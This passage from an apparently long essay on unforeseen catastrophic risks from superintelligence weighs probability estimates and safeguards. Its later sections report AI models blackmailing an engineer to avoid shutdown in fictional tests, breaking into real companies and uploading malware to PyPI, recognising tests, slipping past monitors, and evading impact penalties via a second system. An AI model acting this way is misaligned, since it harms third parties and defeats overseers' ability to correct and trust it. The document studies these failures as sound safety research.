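Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all has a clear meaning. Defining "everything else" seems to require a set of all possibilities from which to subtract the ones a person can describe. This difficulty is serious for "some other theory of physics" but less serious for "something not on our list will make the Earth uninhabitable", because people would understand that outcome even if they had no idea how it would happen.

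Karni and Vierø (2016) later modeled people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and showed how to infer from those people's choices how likely they think such a discovery is. An economist could use the model to measure the probability somebody gives to the catch-all, but not to work out what that probability should be.

### Counting the surprises

One way to choose the probability is to look at how often people have been surprised before. The best-known method is Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't recorded.

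Suppose investigators have a record of 60 harms from new technologies, sorted into kinds, and 12 of the 60 are the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next harm will be of a new kind is

12 / 60 = 20 per cent.

We can see why by picking one of the 60 at random and pretending it happened last. It would have been a new kind only if none of the other 59 was like it, and that is true of 12 of the 60.

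If the next harm is of a new kind, the estimate rises to 13/61, or 21.3 per cent. If it is of a kind already seen several times, the estimate falls to 12/61, or 19.7 per cent. Finding a gap in a list is usually a reason to suspect more gaps, so raising the estimate after a surprise is more sensible than taking the probability of each new theory out of a fixed catch-all, which leaves less probability for the next surprise.

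The result depends on how the investigators categorise the harms. The ozone hole is the only one of its kind if they classify it as "a refrigerant destroys ozone", but one of many if they classify it as "an industrial chemical damages the environment". Very narrow categories make every harm unique and the estimate 100 per cent, while very broad ones make it zero. The investigators therefore need to set the categories before they count, and choose them for a purpose, such as grouping harms that the same precaution would have prevented.

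The 20 per cent is the chance that the next harm will be of a new kind, not the chance that a harm will occur. If the 60 harms happened over 120 years, people should expect a harm every two years and a new kind about every ten.

The method's biggest problem is that it assumes the next harm will come from the same source as the earlier ones. A biologist who has recorded every fish in a lake can't use those records to estimate how much of a first haul from the ocean will be new species. All the recorded harms came from people, who worked at human speed and mostly wanted to go on living. If half of future harms came from a superintelligence, and 80 per cent of those were of new kinds, the chance that the next harm is new would be 50 per cent instead of 20. But nobody has data to estimate the 80 per cent. The historical 20 per cent is probably too low for a system that tries things people never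 have, though we can't say by how much.

Once a superintelligence was running, people could start a new record that counted only the harms it caused. That record would be a suitable basis for a probability at first, but it would stop being suitable whenever the system learned to do something very different.

### When the safety argument is wrong

The other usable method starts from an argument that something is safe and asks how often such arguments fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion has really calculated the risk on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

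P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose the risk is 10⁻¹² if a safety argument is sound and 10⁻⁶ if it has a serious flaw, and the chance of such a flaw is 1 in 1,000. The flawed case adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the sound case adds about 10⁻¹². The total is therefore about 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
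|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.016 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |

The second row shows that a lower estimate barely reduces the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference, put the risk of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a total that low. The third row shows that reducing the chance of a flaw does help. Two fully independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would both be flawed only one time in a million. The fourth row is Ord and colleagues' own example.

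The true flaw rate may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if readers checked them all as closely as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that mistakes can kill. Physicists may be more careful with their calculations, but an argument can also fail because its model leaves something out, as at Castle Bravo, or because the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm, and the true age is more than a hundred times greater.

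The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own reasoning. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The total for the fourth row would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Most flaws in an argument that a collider is safe would leave the collider just as safe, because nothing else suggests that it is dangerous. But if the argument that an indifferent superintelligence will never have a use for the Earth's materials fails, the system has a use for something people need and no reason to leave it for them. A figure of 1 in 10, as in the last row, could easily be too low.

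### A danger that physicists excluded well

Particle colliders are the best example of people ruling out a catastrophe in advance. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. They also feared that the collisions might tip empty space into a lower energy state, destroying everything in a bubble that grew at the speed of light.

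Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that physics "firmly excluded" all of these scenarios. Part of their case was theoretical. Wilczek, who co-wrote the review, had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that accelerators of that era couldn't make black holes, but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later advances in string theory undermined that argument.

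The cosmic-ray argument depends much less on theory. Fast particles from space, many with far more energy than any collider can supply, have been striking the Moon for more than four billion years without destroying it. If an event has already happened naturally a million times as often as people plan to cause it, without disaster, the rule of succession gives a chance of about one in a million that the planned events will cause one.

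The argument also covers disasters that nobody has described. It doesn't require a list of what a collision might do, because any disaster a collision could cause would already have happened to the Moon. Very few other safety arguments have this property.

The safety argument based on the Moon's survival had a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so anything it creates flies off at high speed, whereas two beams colliding head-on can leave a slow strangelet that has time to do damage. Another group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down and end up inside new stars, which would then explode. From the number of exploding stars astronomers see, the group calculated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this calculation. If each step had a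 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the calculation would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the group calculated.

Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out another gap in the argument from the Moon's survival. Observers can exist only where no such disaster has happened, so they would find the Moon intact even if disasters were common. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* tries to get around this by using the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters sterilized space quickly, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this, the paper concludes that the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that this reasoning is fundamentally wrong, because the Earth's formation date doesn't support such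 a limit for most kinds of disaster. The inference seems to require a disaster that also stops later planets from forming, whereas hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to attack planets that already exist.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three layers of argument against the danger that tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped some made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they can lose their charge too, then any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Yet astronomers observe white dwarfs and neutron stars that are very old. All three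 layers would have to fail for the danger to be real.

Ord and colleagues admired this design but thought the collider needed more review. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, keeping the expected number of deaths below 1,000 required a total risk below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also criticizes the assurances about colliders, including the claim that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", which is a standard for criminal trials. A jury that is 99 per cent sure may convict, but a 1 per cent chance of destroying the Earth would mean 80 million expected deaths. These are reasons to demand very strong arguments for safety, and there were several for the colliders.

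### Where nature has run no experiment

The protection weakens as soon as engineers do something that doesn't happen in nature. RHIC was a mild case. It was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei over ten years, but nuclei that heavy are rare among cosmic rays, so Jaffe and colleagues had to argue from similar collisions instead of identical ones.

CFCs were a clearer case, because the air had never naturally contained large amounts of them. There was also no natural precedent for compressing lithium-7 inside a hydrogen bomb, and as far as anyone knows, there is none for mirror bacteria. A superintelligence would make such substances and machines far more often than people do, so a shrinking share of its work would have a natural precedent.

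Cosmic rays are evidence about physical accidents, such as a collision that sets off a chain reaction, but not about what a system will choose to do. The atmosphere has survived billions of years of lightning, volcanoes and asteroid impacts, but that isn't evidence about whether a system will find a use for nitrogen and remove it.

### Whether unknown benefits cancel unknown harms

A sceptic can reply that unforeseen options might be wonderful as well as terrible. If nobody knows anything about them, the good ones should balance the bad ones, and people can ignore both.

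For some actions, the unknown dangers of acting and not acting cancel out. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't somehow destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to. They also consider the objection that a flaw in a safety report could mean the true risk is lower than the report's figure. It could, but a figure of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it could be too low by much more.

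People need a narrow range of conditions to survive, so a large change to the Earth is more likely to harm them than help them. Suppose an unforeseen project changes the average temperature by some amount between a fall of 100 degrees and a rise of 100 degrees, with every value equally likely. Only 12 per cent of the outcomes are within 12 degrees of today's temperature. Any improvement for people would be in that 12 per cent, and most of the other outcomes would be fatal.

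The benefits would also have to be enormous to offset the danger. An unforeseen option could help human survival most by removing some other threat to it, and that benefit is only as large as the threat. Ord and colleagues put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion a year, so a system that prevented these impacts would offset very little danger of its own. If people were otherwise likely to destroy themselves with weapons or engineered diseases, a system that prevented this could offset a lot.

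The objection is strong if the system cares about people, because it would look for good surprises and avoid bad ones. It is also reasonable for small projects that people could reverse. It fails for planet-sized projects run by an indifferent system, which would help people only by accident.

### Whether the reasoning forbids every new technology

Any invention might have a danger nobody has described, and no safety argument is certain. If those were sufficient reasons to stop a superintelligence, they would seem to justify stopping a new phone too.

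Ord and colleagues answer that people needn't worry about events with no plausible mechanism for destroying the world. This works for pencils, but it isn't a safe rule for dangers nobody has described. CFCs, for example, were in use for decades before anyone worked out how they could harm the ozone layer.

A better answer takes into account the project's size and novelty. A new phone uses a few grams of familiar materials at ordinary temperatures, and people can stop making it. Even a bad surprise would probably stay small, whatever caused it. A project that moves an atmosphere's worth of gas has no such limit. So even if both safety arguments have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk can be much lower for the phone, because it poses much less risk if its argument is flawed.

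The difficult cases lie in between, and they include new chemicals that industry wants to release in bulk. The reasoning supports more caution in these cases than people have usually shown. Most such chemicals did no large-scale harm, and delaying all of them would have harmed people too, so an undescribed danger can't be a sufficient reason to stop a project. But the chance of one may still be too large to ignore when the project covers a planet.

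### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to do something unimaginably terrible if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but the stranger can keep making it bigger until the harm, multiplied by the tiny probability that the threat is real, seems to outweigh the money. Critics suspect that arguments about superintelligence also rely on the size of the harm to make up for a tiny probability.

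*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning seriously. It adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. It answers the complaint that these probabilities are only guesses with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against launching it in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

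The first reply works for AI risk in general, because Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover is too high to count as Pascal's mugging. But that estimate doesn't automatically apply to a plan that nobody has described and that might come centuries later, so citing it doesn't answer the objection for this more speculative danger.

Pascal's mugging depends on a threat without limit, but the last column of the earlier table counts only people who are alive today. The expected loss is eight deaths at a total risk of 10⁻⁹, which would hardly justify giving up a very useful technology, and 8,000 at 10⁻⁶. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* notes that researchers often dismiss an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that science would slow down if they didn't, but it calls even a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong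 "alarmingly high" when the whole Earth is at stake.

Very small probabilities can be meaningful. The organizers of a lottery know the odds of winning to many decimal places because they designed the draw. Nobody knows nearly as much about what an indifferent superintelligence would find useful, so a figure such as 10⁻¹⁵ for the danger would need an argument with less than a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of failing badly. The objection succeeds against anyone who accepts such a figure and then relies on trillions of future lives to make it matter. It has little force against someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and counts only people alive today, although that person still has to defend the estimate.

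## Safeguards against dangers that cannot be listed

People may be able to prevent a danger nobody has described, even if they can't say how likely it is. Some safeguards work only against dangers somebody has named, while others cover dangers nobody has thought of but usually block a lot of harmless and useful work.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A list of forbidden acts covers only the dangers people thought of when writing it, and a system barred from one plan will usually find a close substitute. Yudkowsky suggests drawing a cautious boundary around plans that people have approved and ruling out everything else. If nobody has approved taking gas from an inhabited planet, the system in the nitrogen case has to leave our air alone, even though nobody foresaw that it would have a use for nitrogen.

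Societies use both kinds of list. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, but for most of the twentieth century a chemical company could sell almost anything that nobody had banned. Taxol took 21 years to go from a published structure to an approved drug, partly because the bark it came from was scarce, while CFCs reached people's kitchens within a few years.

A list of permitted actions doesn't prevent those actions from having unnoticed side effects. A careful committee in 1930 would probably have approved CFCs. But if it had limited production to 1,000 tonnes a year, the ozone layer would have been safe without anyone thinking about ozone. By 1974, factories were making about 800 times that amount.

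Requiring human approval also blocks every good plan that people haven't approved, which may include most of what would make a superintelligence worth building. If a plan rests on facts the reviewers lack, they must either reject it or approve it on trust.

### Limited tasks

Yudkowsky also suggests giving a system tasks of limited scope instead of a broad goal such as improving the world. People then have to specify only the things they value that the task affects, and the system only has to find an adequate plan. For example, a system whose whole task is to build ten power stations has little reason to use all of a planet's nitrogen.

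Yudkowsky expects this to reduce the problem of unforeseen maxima without eliminating it. A system might keep using resources to become slightly more certain that it had finished. Its instructions would therefore need to limit the time and materials it uses and the degree of certainty it seeks, as well as the number of power stations.

Many limited tasks can add up to a large project. If each one warmed the Earth by a thousandth of a degree, 10,000 of them would warm it by ten degrees, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might approve them all. Limiting the system to tasks that people think of themselves also makes it less useful, because they miss out on projects that only the system would have thought of.

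### Stopping at good enough

Mild optimization means accepting a plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In the earlier example where harmful plans were common among the most useful ones, the best of the million plans had an 80 per cent chance of being harmful. If the system instead picks at random from the best 100,000, the chance is at most 10 per cent, because only 10,000 of the million are harmful.

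The researcher Jessica Taylor calls a system that chooses this way a quantilizer. If a share p of the original plans is harmful and the system picks at random from the top fraction q, the chance of harm is at most

p / q.

This limit holds whatever the harmful plans are, so nobody has to describe them. But it is useful only if p is small, and the best way to make it small is to start with plans that people might have carried out themselves. If one in a million such plans would cause a disaster, a system that picks from the best 1 per cent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one.

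The guarantee weakens as the system makes more decisions. After 10,000 independent choices at that limit, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63 per cent. A system that picks from the best 1 per cent of human plans would probably be about as useful as a very capable person, far less than people want from a superintelligence. A smaller q would allow more unusual plans but also raise the limit on harm.

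Telling the system to stop at any adequate plan gives no such guarantee. Yudkowsky points out that a plan can be adequate for the system's goal and still be bad for people. For example, the first adequate plan it finds might be to take the air.

### Penalties for large effects

An impact penalty reduces a plan's score according to how much the plan changes the world. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019. It measures change by how much an action alters the system's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. These goals can be arbitrary, and the system doesn't pursue them.

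For an action a in situation s, the adjusted score is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ is how well the system could expect to do on auxiliary goal i from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. Because the formula uses only the size of each change, not its direction, the system loses points for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

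Here is an invented version of the nitrogen case with three auxiliary goals:

| | Do nothing | Mine an asteroid | Take the Earth's air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the main task | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Ability to keep a forest alive | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ability to calculate prime numbers | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Ability to store iron in orbit | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Total change, divided by 30 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Adjusted score if λ = 10 | 0 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

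The system mines the asteroid, though nobody told it to protect people or air. The result is the same for any λ between about 6.4 and 75. With a lower λ the system takes the air, and with a higher λ it does nothing. Designers could start with a very high λ and lower it until the system began to do useful work.

The choice of auxiliary goals matters. Without the forest goal, a system with λ = 10 would take the air, which would score 5 points against 4 for mining the asteroid. With λ = 20 it would mine the asteroid, because taking the air would make it much better at calculating primes and that gain would be penalized more heavily. Penalizing gains in power can therefore prevent some harmful plans even if none of the auxiliary goals involves living things. In Turner and colleagues' experiments in small grid worlds, agents with randomly chosen auxiliary goals avoided damage that nobody had specifically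 penalized, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck.

The method has several known failures:

- **It measures the system's abilities instead of people's.** If a by-product of ordinary industry killed everyone without affecting any auxiliary goal, the penalty would be zero.
- **It can miss delayed harm.** Suppose the system launches a fleet that will strip away the air unless the system switches it off. While it can still do that, its abilities have hardly changed, so the penalty for launching is small. It then does nothing, which never incurs a penalty. Designers can reduce this problem by also comparing what would happen if the system stayed inactive for a long time after each choice.
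- **The system can use another machine.** Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it could build a second system without the penalty, then restrict itself so that its own abilities seem unchanged.
- **Doing nothing may be dangerous.** If people live in shelters that the system supplies with air, they need it to keep acting.

The penalty also depends on the system's predictions, so it doesn't help with accidents the system fails to predict. It reduces the system's usefulness most on large beneficial projects. For example, removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere would change the world a great deal, so a penalty strong enough to prevent an unknown disaster might prevent the project too.

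### Values that carry over to new situations

A system that cares about people doesn't need a list of dangers to reject a harmful plan. Good values also reduce its usefulness less than the other safeguards do, because it can still choose any plan that doesn't hurt anyone. It could still cause harm by mistake. Good values are hard to instill because people can train the system only on situations they have thought of, and its values have to carry over to situations they haven't.

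Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on Claude, a family of AI models made by the company Anthropic. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues gave versions of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training, then measured how often they chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one.)

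| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to unforeseen plans. In that training, the AI only advised a person who faced a dilemma, while in the tests the AI itself had the chance to do something wrong. Training on advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19 per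 cent.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about that statement and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through further training by reward.

The effect of training can be narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may be specific to the Claude character it plays.

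Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over well and another didn't. But together they suggest that alignment training does not yet routinely carry over well, even at a company that has studied the problem closely.

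### Models that harmed real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library where programmers download code. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

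In July, Anthropic had accepted that explanation and attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. It later replayed parts of the test with altered evidence. When the changes made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

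The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the test allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realized the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Most of this harm was a means to an end, not a side effect, but the same reasoning could undermine a system's checks for side effects. A superintelligence that cared about people might still dismiss signs that a project would hurt them, because it wanted to finish the project. This would be neither indifference nor an honest mistake, and training a system to value human life wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

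Some details are reassuring. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they did. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning in a separate test, although Anthropic never found its cause.

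### How far this evidence reaches

The nitrogen case is easier than these tests in one respect, because the harm is obvious. The system only has to apply a familiar value to an unfamiliar project. Going from giving advice about dilemmas to behaving well in one is at least a similar kind of step.

But even a low rate of misbehaviour can be too high for a system that acts for centuries. If it had a 1 per cent chance of behaving badly each time it could gain by harming people, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 such situations. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through all of them, it would need a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and only if the tests resembled the situations the system would really face. (These figures treat each occasion as independent. A system with thoroughly good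 values might never fail, and one with a hidden flaw might fail every time a particular situation arose.)

Models can also recognize tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal for that awareness, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

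Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may become less effective as models grow more capable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Today's results show that good values can carry over between situations that people understand, which is some evidence that they could carry over further. But the results don't show that such values would survive six hundred years of discoveries and changes to the system itself.

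People could monitor the system in case its values fail. According to *Returning to ARC*, even researchers who are optimistic about monitoring expect it to break down once people can't recognize harmful behaviour when someone points it out. That would happen with a strongly uncontainable system. Monitoring may become difficult sooner. Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors would have accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

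### What tests can find

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove that a system has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a certain kind. With better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent on its first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

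Barnett and Thiergart also point out that evaluators have to know which abilities to look for. They suggest that a language model trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss. Nobody can write a test for such a threat before someone has thought of it. Developers also can't rely on seeing a weaker version first, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its expected warning sign.

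In the Anthropic incidents, for example, the company had tested its models extensively before release, but never with a security exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution. It has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as serious. That search was useful because the company knew by then what to look for.

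Researchers have made faster progress on failures they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If AI can quickly fix any problem that people can measure, unmeasured problems will make up a growing share of the remaining risk.

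Tests can still help with unlisted dangers if they measure general habits. Developers can check whether a system considers who might be harmed before it starts a new project, or whether it stops when the evidence is unclear, without having to imagine the nitrogen computer. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that tempting a system to misbehave can show that it is unsafe but never that it is safe, because a capable system may notice the test. This is correct, but a failed test is still a useful warning.

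### Starting small and keeping a way back

Introducing a technology in stages can limit the damage from dangers that engineers haven't identified. Suppose a superintelligence wants to release a billion tonnes of a new substance. It could start with 1,000 tonnes a year and increase the rate tenfold after each decade without harm. The full release would then take sixty years. By Ord's figures, a system that waited that long would lose about one part in 80 million of everything it could reach. A human company would probably consider that delay unacceptable.

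Each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear, and someone has to measure the right thing, which nobody did for decades with CFCs. Some harms also grow much faster than the dose, so one safe stage doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe. Being able to undo the project helps, but it can't reverse every harm. A system that stored the Earth's nitrogen in tanks could put it back, but it couldn't revive people who had already suffocated.

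A staged release can also start too late, because developers could lose control of a powerful system while training it or using it internally, as Barnett and Thiergart warn. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests. An indifferent superintelligence would follow a cautious schedule only if someone could make it. Staging is therefore most useful for a system that cares about people or that people can still stop.

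### Requiring developers to look

Governments could require developers to search for risks that aren't on any official list. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to look for risks beyond the four it names, which include loss of control and help with biological weapons.

People searching for dangers can't find those they can't imagine, and by Dellsén's formula, a poor search that finds nothing should reassure people very little. Regulators could make searches more informative by hiding known flaws in a system and reporting how many the developer's team found, but this would measure only the team's skill at finding flaws that somebody had already thought of. A thorough search might also uncover one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, and a written list of those would be dangerous.

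### Whether one safe system is enough

Nielsen doubts that giving individual systems good values would make the world safe. He argues that understanding nature as deeply as possible is a clear goal, while people disagree about what counts as good values, so it will always be easier to build a system without restrictions. Armies, criminals or idealists could use unrestricted systems to find dangers that a well-behaved one would have withheld. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give far more help in producing agents that could cause a pandemic.

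Nielsen thinks much alignment work has increased the danger. Training from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success attracted enormous investment in more powerful AI. He would prefer more work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies, but admits he can't see a complete path from that work to safety.

Institutions have usually adapted to new technologies by dealing with problems as they arose, and they would have AI to help them. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response and expects it to work in the short term, but he doubts that institutions could keep up with very rapid discoveries. His argument applies less to the nitrogen case, where a single system already runs most of the solar system's industry and could probably stop anyone from building a rival. That system's values would matter more than anyone else's. Nielsen acknowledges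 this kind of exception, but only for an organization with totalitarian power, which few people would accept as a safeguard.

### A permanent ban

In his interview for The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that a pause would not be enough and that people should never build a general superintelligence. He said they could instead train narrow tools for particular problems, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold. He wants the United States and China to make the leading companies stop together, since any company that stopped alone would expect others to replace it. He thinks both governments have a selfish reason to agree, because they would lose power to anything more capable than all humans combined.

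A ban would prevent every danger that comes from a superintelligence, whether or not anyone had described it. People could still find a recipe for ruin themselves, perhaps with the narrow tools that Yampolskiy would allow. They would also give up more under a ban than under any other safeguard, because they would lose whatever a safe superintelligence could have done, including protecting them from other threats. Yampolskiy, however, expects narrow tools to provide most of the economic and scientific benefits.

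A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to stop everyone, forever, although Yampolskiy says that "not doing things is very easy". He objects that controls on a superintelligence would have to work without a single failure, and the same is true of a permanent ban. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody secretly broke the ban, it would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting six hundred years. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 5,700. Yampolskiy also says that the cost of running AI is collapsing, which would make violations harder to detect.

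However, inspectors might discover an illegal project before it succeeded, and governments could strengthen the ban after each attempt to evade it. If people lose control of a superintelligence, they may not get a second chance. A ban could be worthwhile even if it eventually failed, because it would give people more time to learn how to build a system with good values.
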